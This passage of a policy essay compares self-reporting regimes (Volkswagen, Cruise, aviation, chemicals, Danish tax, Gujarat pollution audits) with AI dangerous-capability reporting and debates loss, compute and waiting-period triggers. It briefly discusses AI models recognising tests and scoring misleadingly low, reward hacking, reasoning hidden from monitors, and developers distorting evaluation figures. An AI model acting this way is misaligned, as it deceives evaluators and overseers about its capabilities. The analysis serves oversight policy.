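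The comparison is better evidence of how many injuries were missing than of why they were missing. Some people who keep logs misunderstand the rules, and a company that is careless about safety may also be careless about paperwork. The German banks reported some estimates that didn't affect their capital, but the contractors had no similar set of injuries that they could record without consequences, so researchers can't say how much of the gap was deliberate.

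### Volkswagen's test-detecting software

Volkswagen's emissions fraud leaves much less doubt about intent. American regulators rely heavily on carmakers' own emissions tests when they approve new models. Starting with the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected an official test from clues such as speed, air pressure and the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the emissions controls fully during a test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen staff had concluded that they could not design a diesel engine that both met the American limit and attracted enough customers.

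The software was built to detect the official test, so repeating that test would not have exposed the fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to measure emissions on the road with portable equipment. In 2014 they reported that two Volkswagen models far exceeded the limit. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a fix that did not solve them. It admitted the truth in September 2015, after regulators said they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an adequate explanation.

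Volkswagen put software that cheated emissions tests in about 11 million cars worldwide. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States, including obstruction of justice, and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. With buybacks, compensation and other cases, the scandal eventually cost it more than €30 billion. The prospect of penalties did not stop the fraud, perhaps because the people responsible thought nobody would test the cars on the road.

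### Cruise's report of a crash

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise had to report the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator. Its first written report described the collision but left out the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that Cruise had not shown it footage of the dragging, and that it learned about the dragging from another government agency. Cruise said it had shown the department the full video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that staff who knew about the dragging did not mention it. They had meant for officials to see it in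 the video, but internet problems probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly.

The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because it believed the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise later paid $1.5 million to the federal regulator and $112,500 to California's utilities commission. It also paid a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report. These penalties totaled about $2.1 million, a small amount for a company on which General Motors had spent billions. Losing the permits did the company far more damage. Cruise stopped operating its driverless cars nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

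Cruise's omission was easier to expose than an understated test result would be, because there was an injured person, a video and more than one agency asking questions. Even so, the company's first report misled a regulator about the most damaging fact.

### What dangerous-capability testing has in common

Three features recur in these cases: discretion over what to measure or report, a sharp threshold, and weak outside data. The table compares each case with tests of dangerous capabilities on these features.

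| | Discretion | Sharp threshold | Outside data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank trading | Assumptions in the risk model | Five exceptions in a year | Daily losses |
| Bank loans | Estimated probability of default | None, since the cost rises gradually | Defaults, often years later |
| Workplace injuries | Choice and description of treatment | First aid or medical treatment | Medical claims, if available |
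| Volkswagen | Control of the car's software | Legal emissions limit | Road tests, which were rare |
| Cruise | What to include in its account | None | Video and an injured person |
| Dangerous AI capabilities | Choice of tests, elicitation and reading of the result | Capability threshold | A few outside tests, or actual misuse |

AI developers have at least as much discretion as the banks had, and there is less outside data to check their reports against. Supervisors can compare a bank's estimates with the results of hundreds of trading days or thousands of loans. A developer issues only a few ratings a year, and a dangerous ability may exist for a long time before anyone misuses it. Even a bias as large as the German banks' would be almost impossible to detect statistically from so few cases.

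A sharp threshold can encourage either caution or distortion. Banks near the top of the green zone seem to have been careful, because supervisors counted how often actual losses exceeded the risk the banks had reported. An employer, by contrast, can keep an injury below the recording threshold by choosing how it is treated. AI developers are more like employers than banks, since they usually run the tests that determine whether a model has crossed the threshold.

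Volkswagen's case also has a parallel in AI models that recognise when they are being tested. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect tests, but a model can learn to do so without anyone intending it. A developer could therefore benefit from a misleadingly low score on a test for dangerous capabilities without having arranged it, and an outsider who repeated the test might get the same score.

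In the German study, Behn and colleagues compared what banks told supervisors about a borrower with the interest they charged it. Researchers could look for distortion in AI in a similar way, by comparing what a developer tells regulators about a model's hacking ability with what it tells customers about closely related programming skills. The trading study suggests that, if developers behave like banks, their reports will be least reliable when a delay would hurt them most, for instance when they are short of money or falling behind a rival.

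## Regimes that obtained more accurate reports

Some regulators in aviation, chemicals, pollution control and tax have done better than the bank supervisors at obtaining information that people or companies had reason to hide. They did this by making honest reporting less damaging to the reporter, by making hidden facts more likely to come out, or by getting the measurement from someone else. The evidence is uneven. In Denmark and in the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers ran randomised experiments and compared reports with a separate check. For the other regimes, the evidence is mostly counts of reports, which are harder to interpret.

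### Aviation's confidential reports

In December 1974 an airliner descending towards Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Another airline's crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks earlier, but their warning had gone only to that airline's own pilots. *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from the American pilots' association AOPA, traces the country's confidential reporting system to a lack of shared information before a crash that year.

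The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) launched a voluntary reporting programme in 1975. The FAA can fine pilots and suspend their licences, so they had good reason not to report their own mistakes to it. Within months it had arranged for NASA, which can't punish pilots, to receive and analyse the reports.

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the current rules. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and anyone else can send NASA reports of anything unsafe. NASA deletes details that could identify the people involved, and the FAA promises not to ask for the original reports. A regulation also bars the FAA from using the reports to punish people, except for reports of accidents or crimes.

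Reporting also gives a pilot some protection. NASA time-stamps the part of the form with the pilot's name, sends it back, and normally keeps no copy. If the FAA learns of the same violation from another source, the pilot can use this slip to prove they reported it. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it imposes no fine or suspension. Suppose a pilot strays into restricted airspace and estimates a 10% chance that the FAA will find out and impose a suspension costing $20,000. Reporting doesn't raise the chance of being found out, and it removes an expected loss of $2,000.

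The immunity applies only if the violation was inadvertent, the pilot reported it within 10 days, and the FAA had not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years. Crimes, accidents and events that reveal a lack of competence don't qualify. NASA forwards reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to crash investigators and the FAA, without removing the names. The protection therefore mainly covers near misses and small lapses.

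NASA has received more than 1.5 million reports, according to the pilot-training site Boldmethod. People will evidently report mistakes when it is safe and useful, but we can't tell from the total what share of mistakes they report, or how truthfully. Reports could double because flying became more dangerous, because more pilots heard about the immunity, or because several crew members began to report each incident. AOPA notes that pilots often file to get the waiver, so the reports probably over-represent incidents that the FAA might have noticed anyway. To measure accuracy, researchers would need to take a list of incidents from an independent source, such as radar records, and count how many had a matching report.

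AI developers are harder to keep anonymous than pilots because so few companies build the most advanced models. A report that a model broke out of a hardened browser could reveal which company built it. A developer that reports a dangerous capability also has to pay for the safeguards, whereas a pilot pays nothing when the FAA acts on a report, for instance by correcting a confusing chart.

### Chemical companies' duty to report risks

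Section 8(e) of the US Toxic Substances Control Act is the closest parallel to a duty to report a dangerous capability, because it covers what a company learns about its own product, often before anyone can show that the product has hurt people. *Toxic Substances*, by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) Alumni Association, explains that the provision responded to a concern that manufacturers had not promptly disclosed dangers. One example was evidence that vinyl chloride, a chemical used to make plastic, caused a rare liver cancer in workers.

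A company that makes, imports, processes or distributes a chemical must immediately inform the EPA if it obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment. According to EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991), the information doesn't have to prove the risk. The more serious the effect, the less evidence of exposure a company needs before it must report. If an animal study finds a significant increase in tumours, the company should report it without first weighing it against other evidence or asking whether anyone is exposed to the chemical.

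This rule leaves companies less room for interpretation than a capability threshold does. An AI developer can treat a high score as one piece of evidence among many and conclude that its model is below the threshold. Under section 8(e), the EPA expects a company to report a worrying result before deciding what it means.

A report doesn't automatically lead to restrictions. According to *Notification of Substantial Risk of Injury to Health and the Environment*, the EPA screens every notice and then decides whether to look further. But the agency publishes whatever the company hasn't claimed as confidential, so customers or injured workers' lawyers can read it. Some companies have told the EPA that their findings led them to change labels or stop production. A company that failed to report, however, faced a penalty of up to $25,000 a day until 1997, and somewhat more after that.

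The duty covers only information that a company obtains, so a company can avoid reporting by choosing not to look. Large and medium-sized companies send nearly all the notices, which EPA attributes mainly to their ability to pay for toxicity tests. EPA now expects about 552 notices a year from only 35 companies.

### The 1991 amnesty

By 1991 the EPA had found in enforcement cases that some companies were wrongly discounting worrying results. Companies complained that the very high penalties discouraged them from searching their old files. The EPA denied that it had changed the rules, but it offered a one-time deal.

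A company that registered had to search its files and send in every study it should have reported. It paid $15,000 for each study of effects in humans and $6,000 for any other study, up to a total of $1 million, and gave up its right to a hearing. In return, the EPA dropped all other civil penalties for reporting those studies late. Without the deal, the penalty for one study reported a year late could in theory have reached $9.1 million.

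The cap limited the cost of reporting thoroughly. A company reached $1 million after 167 ordinary studies, and further studies cost it nothing more. Under the original timetable, companies had three months to register and then about six months to search, so many had to commit before they knew how much they would find. EPA (1991) later allowed extensions for companies with many records, but it urged them to send studies as they found them and looked unfavorably on requests from companies that had sent nothing.

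The EPA also announced that it would actively pursue companies that stayed out of the amnesty. If a participant found a study and wrongly decided not to send it, the amnesty didn't cover that study and the usual penalties applied. A company that was unsure whether to send a study was therefore better off sending it.

By 1996 the EPA had settled with 123 companies. Accounts of the programme usually put the number of late studies above 10,000, which would be about two-fifths of the 25,222 notices the EPA counted from 1977 to December 2025. So many late studies are good evidence that ordinary reporting had failed for years. They are weaker evidence that companies then told the EPA everything, because nobody independently searched their files, and at least one participant left out something important. Some of the studies may have been unimportant, since companies had reason to send doubtful ones.

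### DuPont's missing data on PFOA

DuPont had used the chemical PFOA for Teflon products at a plant in West Virginia since 1951. In 1981 it tested the blood of pregnant workers and their babies and obtained the first direct human evidence that PFOA passes from mother to fetus. It did not send this evidence to the EPA. It joined the amnesty and settled in October 1996, but still did not report the 1981 results. In 1997 the EPA asked for "known toxicological information" about PFOA under a waste permit, and DuPont replied without mentioning them.

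The EPA learned of the results in March 2001 from Robert Bilott, a lawyer who had obtained DuPont's documents while suing the company over contaminated drinking water. The documents also indicated that DuPont had known since 1987 that water in nearby homes contained more PFOA than the company's own guideline allowed. The EPA's memorandum on the settlement lists eight alleged violations. Bilott exposed another of the eight in 2004 with blood tests of 12 residents, whose PFOA levels ranged from about 3 to 26 times the national average. Three more concerned 1997 rat studies, which EPA staff found in 41 boxes of documents that DuPont handed over during negotiations.

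The EPA could in theory have sought $183.8 million for the 1981 results alone. The table shows how a judge could have reduced that.

| If the judge had decided that | Maximum penalty for the 1981 results |
|---|---|
| Every day of silence from 1981 to 2001 counted at the full rate | $183.8 million |
| Only days within five years of the EPA's complaint counted | $16.6 million |
| The silence had not directly disrupted the EPA's work on risks | $6.1 million |
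| The EPA had sued too late | Nothing |

DuPont was ready to argue that the results merely confirmed animal data and did not establish a substantial risk. No judge had ever imposed the full daily penalty for a breach of section 8(e), so the EPA settled in 2005. DuPont paid a $10.25 million fine for all eight alleged violations and promised to spend $6.25 million on research and school safety projects. The Los Angeles Times reported that DuPont admitted no liability. According to *DuPont PFOA Settlement Includes $16.5 Million in Fines, Upgrades* (2005), a spokesperson said DuPont had interpreted the reporting requirements differently.

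The amnesty had also weakened the EPA's case, which shows that an amnesty with unclear limits can protect the kind of concealment it was supposed to end. Over five years the agency had changed the amnesty's terms through notices, letters, waivers and addenda, and DuPont claimed that these had excused it from reporting contamination such as the polluted drinking water. The judge admitted to having "great difficulty making sense" of the documents, and the EPA concluded that it might recover nothing for the drinking water.

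The fine was the largest administrative penalty the EPA had ever obtained, but it was small compared with what DuPont stood to lose if the facts about PFOA came out. In 2017 DuPont and Chemours, a company it had spun off, agreed to pay $671 million to settle about 3,550 residents' injury claims. If a company expects disclosure to cost that much and sees a 50% chance that the truth will come out anyway, disclosure is cheaper only if concealment carries a penalty of more than $671 million on top of the claims. The comparison is crude because a report in 1981 might have prevented much of the harm and therefore many of the claims.

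Even so, the case seems to have encouraged other reports. The EPA noted a significant increase in submissions after it filed its first complaint in July 2004. According to the Center for Public Integrity, DuPont itself told the EPA in May 2006 that it had failed to submit 176 rat studies, and the agency decided that 57 were reportable. In 2010 DuPont agreed to pay $3.3 million, or about $58,000 a study, nearly ten times the price of reporting an animal study under the amnesty.

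The EPA had seen a similar reaction to an earlier case against Hewlett-Packard over export notices. According to EPA's *TSCA Enforcement Environmental Results*, the agency changed its penalty policy so that it could punish such violations in future, and an industry association then arranged for companies to disclose more than 10,000 of them. But those were paperwork failures, which are much less damaging to admit than a health risk.

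### Lower fines for polluters that confess

The EPA's audit policy, which reduces fines for companies that find, disclose and fix their own environmental violations, has mostly led companies to disclose minor ones. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, Pfaff and Sanchirico compared cases under the policy from 1994 to 1999 with the EPA's standard administrative cases. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the disclosed violations, but 17% of those in the standard cases. The average fine, before any discount for disclosure, was $5,674 per violation under the policy and $17,800 in the standard cases.

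How the EPA calculates the discount may explain much of this. It waives only the part of the fine that reflects the seriousness of the violation, and still charges the company for the money it saved by breaking the rules. As in Kaplow and Shavell's theory, a company that sees a 10% chance of being discovered gains from confessing only if the waiver covers more than 90% of the fine. The telephone company GTE, which had failed to notify authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid, had saved only $52,264 by not notifying them, so the EPA waived the other $2.38 million, or 98% of the fine. A factory that saved millions by not installing pollution controls would have a much smaller share of its fine waived.

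Pfaff and Sanchirico couldn't test this explanation systematically, and they offer others. Record-keeping failures may be cheaper to find than illegal emissions, and a company that admits to emissions may invite lawsuits from its neighbours.

Leniency also seems to work better when companies feel watched. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that plants were more likely to disclose violations under the policy if regulators had recently inspected them or taken other enforcement action against them, and if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. An inspection may remind managers that the EPA could find violations they don't disclose. But regulators don't choose plants at random, so inspected plants may have had more violations to disclose.

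Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that plants that disclosed violations and committed to self-policing later improved their compliance and environmental performance, on average. Regulators shifted their attention to other plants, which the results suggest was reasonable.

In the 2008 version of that paper, Toffel and Short found that accidents and other abnormal events that released toxic pollution declined among self-policing plants with clean records, but they found no evidence of a decline at plants with a history of problems. A company's reporting of its own violations is therefore a useful sign of good management mainly when regulators already had reason to trust the company. The companies also chose whether to take part, and some may have been improving anyway.

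### Danish taxpayers and third-party reports

Danish tax authorities rely much less on taxpayers' own reports. Employers, banks and other institutions report most income directly to the authorities, who enter it on the taxpayer's return. Taxpayers add the rest themselves, including most income from self-employment. They gain nothing by understating wages that their employer has already reported, but a plumber who leaves out a cash payment may never be caught.

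Kleven and colleagues (2011) worked with the tax authority on an experiment involving more than 40,000 taxpayers. The authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the rest. The auditors found that tax returns left out about 0.3% of the income reported by third parties and about 40% of self-reported income. Third parties reported about 95% of all income, so people evaded tax on about 2% of the total.

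The next year, the authority sent letters to randomly chosen employees before their returns became final. Some letters warned that it would certainly audit the recipient, and others gave a 50% chance of an audit. People who received letters declared more of the income that only they reported, as did people whom the authority had audited the year before. Neither group changed how much it declared of the income that third parties also reported, because there was little of it left to hide.

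The difference between 0.3% and 40% is only a rough measure of the effect of third-party reporting. Self-employed people may differ from employees in other ways, and their income is often harder to define. Auditors also miss some cash payments, so the true gap could be larger. But personal characteristics such as age and sex explained much less of the evasion than the type of income did, so employees' honesty about their wages probably owed more to their employers' reports than to their character.

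Third-party reporting works because employers already know what they pay and usually gain little by understating it. No outside party automatically learns what an unreleased AI model can do. Cloud companies could report how much computing power a developer used, and customers could report what a released model did for them, but neither report would include the results of a developer's private tests of whether its model can help build weapons.

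### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Gujarat already had outside auditors, but they had strong reasons to lie. The state requires its most polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year. The factories chose and paid the auditors, and a report that revealed excessive pollution could get the factory fined or closed. Before the experiment, auditors and factories said that a factory could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300. That was often less than the cost of measuring the pollution, so some auditors had probably not measured it.

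Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator. They took 473 factories and left about half under the existing system. For the other half, they made four changes:

- They randomly assigned each factory an auditor, which it had to use.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
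- They sent engineers to repeat a random 20% of the readings without warning.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely put a factory within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. The new system reduced the rate of false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The old reports were especially inaccurate for particulates, fine particles that damage health. Duflo and colleagues found that auditors reported that only 7% of factories were over the limit, when 59% were.

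Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully about the factories in the new one, so much of the difference must come from their incentives rather than their competence or principles. The old system already had formal safeguards, including a rule that let the regulator decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports, but these had little effect without regular checks on the readings.

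Factories in the new system also polluted less. Six months after the last audit visit, a separate survey found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower, or about a fifth of the typical variation in readings. The largest cuts came from the dirtiest factories, which also faced the most risk because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit.

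Duflo and colleagues made the four changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The improvement in the second year suggests that paying for accuracy helped, but they did not randomise that payment separately. The regulator adopted random assignment, fixed fees and repeat measurements in its revised scheme of January 2015, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*. Illinois's AI audits will have only some of these features, since the developer will still choose and pay its auditor.

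### Leniency, detection and outside measurement

The table compares what persuaded people to report in each regime and how good the evidence is.

| Regime | Main source of better reports | Measured result | Weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Leniency, and a recipient that can't punish | More than 1.5 million reports | No count of unreported incidents |
| Chemicals | Capped penalties, with a threat of full ones | 123 companies settled, after sending thousands of late studies | No independent search of company files |
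| US pollution | Leniency, which worked better after inspections | Mostly minor violations disclosed; better compliance later | Companies chose whether to take part |
| Danish tax | Reports from employers and banks | About 0.3% of income missing, compared with 40% of self-reported income | The two kinds of income differ |
| Gujarat | Independent auditors and repeat measurements | 80% fewer false passes; less pollution | Four changes made together |

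Leniency worked best where confessing had minor consequences, as with pilots' mistakes and missing paperwork. The chemical amnesty brought in more serious information, but the EPA had also promised to pursue companies that did not join. DuPont joined and still withheld its most damaging results, so neither reduced penalties nor the threat of enforcement was enough where the facts could put a major product at risk.

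The best evidence comes from the two regimes that took measurement away from the interested party. Accurate reports could still hurt that party, since Danish employees paid tax on their wages and Gujarat's factories could face closure. Reports became accurate because the people who stood to lose no longer controlled the numbers. Gujarat's factories also polluted less once the regulator had better information, which is evidence against the worry that confidential reporting might inform regulators without making the public safer.

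These methods would be harder to apply to AI evaluations. A second engineer can repeat a pollution reading in a day with standard equipment and knows what to measure, but two competent teams can get very different scores from the same AI model without either cheating. A regulator could still repeat a random sample of a developer's tests and publish the differences, which would catch scores falsely reported as just below a danger threshold.

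Repeat tests would not reveal a danger that only the developer had thought to test for. Similarly, air samples from DuPont's plant would not have revealed what the company knew about its workers' babies. To learn of such dangers, regulators would need a reporting duty like section 8(e), which applies to worrying evidence before the developer has decided what it proves, and people who could expose a breach of that duty, as Bilott did.

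## What should the cost be attached to?

Gujarat's regulator got better readings by changing who took them. A regulator can also change what triggers the burden on a developer. A rule could apply when a model reaches a certain test score, when its training uses a certain amount of computing power, or when the developer finishes any new model. Each trigger gives the developer something different to avoid, and some are much easier to fake than others. OpenAI and Anthropic argued publicly about these triggers in November and December 2026, using figures they had previously kept secret.

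### A limit based on how well a model predicts text

Developers train a large language model in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict text one token at a time. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as programming problems, and the training strengthens the behavior that earned a good score. Pretraining loss measures how well the model predicts text it has not seen after the first stage.

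If a model gives a 50% probability to the token that comes next, its loss on that token is −ln(0.5), or about 0.69. At 90% the loss is 0.11, and at 10% it is 2.30. The model's loss, also called its log-perplexity, is the average over many tokens, and lower is better.

On 22 November OpenAI published a post in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave the log-perplexity of its models on a sample of the company's own code. The table shows his figures as the typical probability (a geometric average) that each model gives to the right token, assuming he used natural logarithms.

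| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Pachocki doesn't know what those further abilities will be, and warns that developers may not be testing for them. That is his main reason for using loss. Ordinary tests become too easy within a few years, but a fall in loss would still show that a developer had built a stronger model.

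He proposed that developers agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross it until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific milestone, such as finding a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning. Further limits would follow.

The first limit might apply soon. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then. In November OpenAI already had an unreleased model with a loss of 0.732. OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months at the recent pace, or in nearly a year and a half at the older pace.

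Loss hardly depends on elicitation, which is a clear advantage over tests of dangerous capabilities. The tester runs a fixed text through the model and records the probabilities, without having to choose prompts, tools or a number of attempts. Refusals don't matter either, because developers do most refusal training after they measure loss.

Pachocki conceded that loss has four weaknesses as a measure. Developers use different test texts and training data, so their figures are hard to compare. Loss doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. It leaves out progress made after pretraining, including the large gains from written reasoning. And nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach, because part of any text is unpredictable. Near that minimum, a small improvement in loss could accompany a large gain in ability.

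Comparing losses is harder still because developers divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 800. If one developer divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800, the models' average losses per token are 0.80 and 1.00, and a limit of 0.90 would stop only one of them. Microsoft avoided this problem by testing its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's text, divided into tokens OpenAI's way. The result was 0.819, which Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman, quoted by Mowshowitz, put in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Suleyman suggested that developers who divide text differently could report loss per byte.

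### The weaker model would have stopped first

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

One is that loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's loss figures with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports these results:

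| OpenAI model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

If developers had agreed to halt any model with a loss below 0.89, they would have halted GPT-4.5 but not o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher on the index. Epoch AI, the research group that created the index, estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that pace, 12 points is about ten months of progress.

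Epoch AI's scores support Kaplan's figures for the two reasoning models. Epoch puts o1 at 142.7 and o3 at 147.1, with a 90% confidence interval of 145.3 to 148.5 for o3. Anthropic's 149 is slightly above that range, but not by enough to change the order of the models.

The example is weaker evidence against Pachocki's proposal than it first appears, because OpenAI trained o3 to reason at length but did not train GPT-4.5 that way. A model that starts with a lower loss would probably have gained at least as much from that training. A limit on loss therefore restricts what a developer could later build from a model. But loss is a poor measure of what the finished model can do, so Pachocki was right to want other measurements as well.

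Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under a cap on loss. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability scores at a fixed loss rose 52% as fast as the scores of the best such models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same ratio applied to the leading companies, a cap would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would, especially since a cap would push developers to put more effort into improving models in other ways.

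### What it costs to fake a number

Kaplan's objection about gaming matters most for concealment. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he described several ways to make a model's loss look worse without weakening the finished product. A developer can change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, train the model on goals besides predicting the next token, or let the format of the test text drift from that of the training data. Customers never see the loss, so worsening it barely hurts the developer's business. To lower a broad capability score, a developer would have to make its product worse or lie, and an audit is more likely to expose a lie than any of these changes.

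The earlier formula for honest reporting can include this difference. Let W be what the distortion itself costs the developer, for instance in lost sales. With C, p and F as before, the developer reports honestly if

C ≤ W + p(C + F)

For the hypothetical developer facing a $200 million burden and a 10% chance of detection, the penalty has to be $1.8 billion if distorting the number costs nothing. If distorting it would cost the developer $150 million in sales, a penalty of $300 million is enough. If the lost sales would exceed $180 million, no penalty is needed.

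Kaplan's comparison works best for abilities that developers advertise. A developer wants high scores in programming and mathematics, and lowering those scores would lose it customers. But it can run weak tests of whether its model helps with biological weapons without changing the product, so W is close to zero for that ability, as it is for loss.

Pachocki points out that perplexity has kept tracking general ability through years of research teams working to lower it. But those teams had no reason to want a high perplexity. Its accuracy when a low figure brought no restrictions is weak evidence of how accurate it would be under a limit. Similarly, German banks did not underestimate default risk on the loans where their estimates had no effect on how much capital they had to hold.

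Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would shift effort towards riskier training. Developers could use much more reinforcement learning on smaller pretrained models, or avoid the limit by doing ordinary text prediction in the later stage. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a badly designed reward in one of them can teach a model to chase scores. Kaplan also gave misbehaviour scores, where lower is better, for four Claude models that went through later training at the same time. The smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19, and the largest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67.

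Four models from one company are weak evidence, and Kaplan noted that Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of them to recognise a test. Stronger pretraining is also risky, because it lets models do more reasoning without writing it down. Kaplan accepts this but expects the models that monitor them to improve too. Whoever is right about the risk, a developer that shifted its effort in this way could report its loss accurately and still gain the dangerous ability in a stage that the limit didn't cover.

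### Computing power

SB 53 assigns duties to developers based on an input, the computing power used to train a model. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explained that governments had largely assumed more advanced AI would come from larger-scale pretraining. The shift towards reasoning models was already weakening that assumption.

Anthropic has now weakened it further. Kaplan and his colleague Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, the threshold in SB 53, and many with far fewer. Kaplan thinks better algorithms could let a developer stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that threshold in a single training run.

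SB 53 counts the compute used in a model's original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, so a developer can't get below the threshold by moving work from one stage to another. But the total covers only one model and excludes the experiments through which a developer learns to train more efficiently.

The law covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, at least one model above the threshold of 10^26 operations. Anthropic said "most" of its models were below the threshold, so the law probably still covers it because of the others. But the duty to publish a summary of risk assessments applies only when a developer releases a model above the threshold, so Anthropic could legally release a very capable model below the threshold without that summary. A rival whose models were all below the threshold would have no duties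 under the law, however capable those models were.

Since June, Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs for large developers. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* reports that McCandlish thinks this could affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently. That makes the proposal more credible than one that would mainly burden its competitors. McCandlish also said that relying on the 10^26 threshold had left the Hugging Face breach outside the rules. But California's narrow definition of an incident would arguably have excluded it anyway.

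A compute threshold gives developers little reason to avoid testing, because they know roughly how much computing power a model will take even before they have any test results. To misstate the total, they would have to falsify records, which an inspector could compare with those of cloud companies and chip suppliers. But developers can stay below the threshold without misreporting anything while their models improve. If the computing power needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, an ability that took 10^26 operations in 2026 would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in 2028.

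Some people would instead limit the total computing power that a company uses to make AI more capable. Companies could then evade the limit by relabeling capabilities research as other work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, tried to write a definition that would prevent this. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than leave out useful capabilities research. Counting everything a company does would be simplest, but it would restrict the company's safety research.

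### Waiting after every new model

An event can also trigger a burden, whatever the tests show. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called for laws to prevent AI systems from building their own successors without human involvement. Under his proposal, a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to make future models more capable. A government agency could extend the wait substantially.

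Suppose such a wait cost the hypothetical developer $60 million for every model, the same as its average cost when only a dangerous finding triggers the $200 million delay. The developer could no longer avoid that cost by skipping the tests. It would therefore test whenever the value of knowing and the penalty for ignorance together exceeded the price of the tests (V + N > t, instead of V + N > 60 + t).

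The drawback is that the developer pays the same $60 million for a harmless model, and can deploy a dangerous one after the same wait whether or not its safeguards are ready. A fixed wait gives people time to examine a model, but it can't replace a rule about how to act on what they find.

Amodei's version would apply only to models with "significantly greater capabilities," so it isn't purely an event trigger. Someone has to decide which models qualify, and a developer that made the decision itself could understate an improvement to avoid the wait.

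The event that triggers the rule also matters. In Anthropic's figures, an internal model from September scored 181.8 on the company's capability index. Fable 5.2, released in November as its strongest public model, scored 179.4. A rule that applied only at release would have missed the stronger model while staff could already use it. A rule that applied when training ended would cover that model, but developers save many versions during training. They could use a nearly finished version for research, or delay declaring it finished.

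Anthropic is trying a 14-day version of the rule on itself. It has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026) adds that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, is moving more than 100 others, and will extend the delay if its safeguards aren't good enough by January.

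Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders can't verify any of this. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November start date or will see when training begins. The 14-day rule exempts safety, security and alignment research, and Anthropic decides which work qualifies. Anthropic's share prospectus, filed on 26 October, is some evidence that the delay is real, because it already mentioned a delay of more than a month and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

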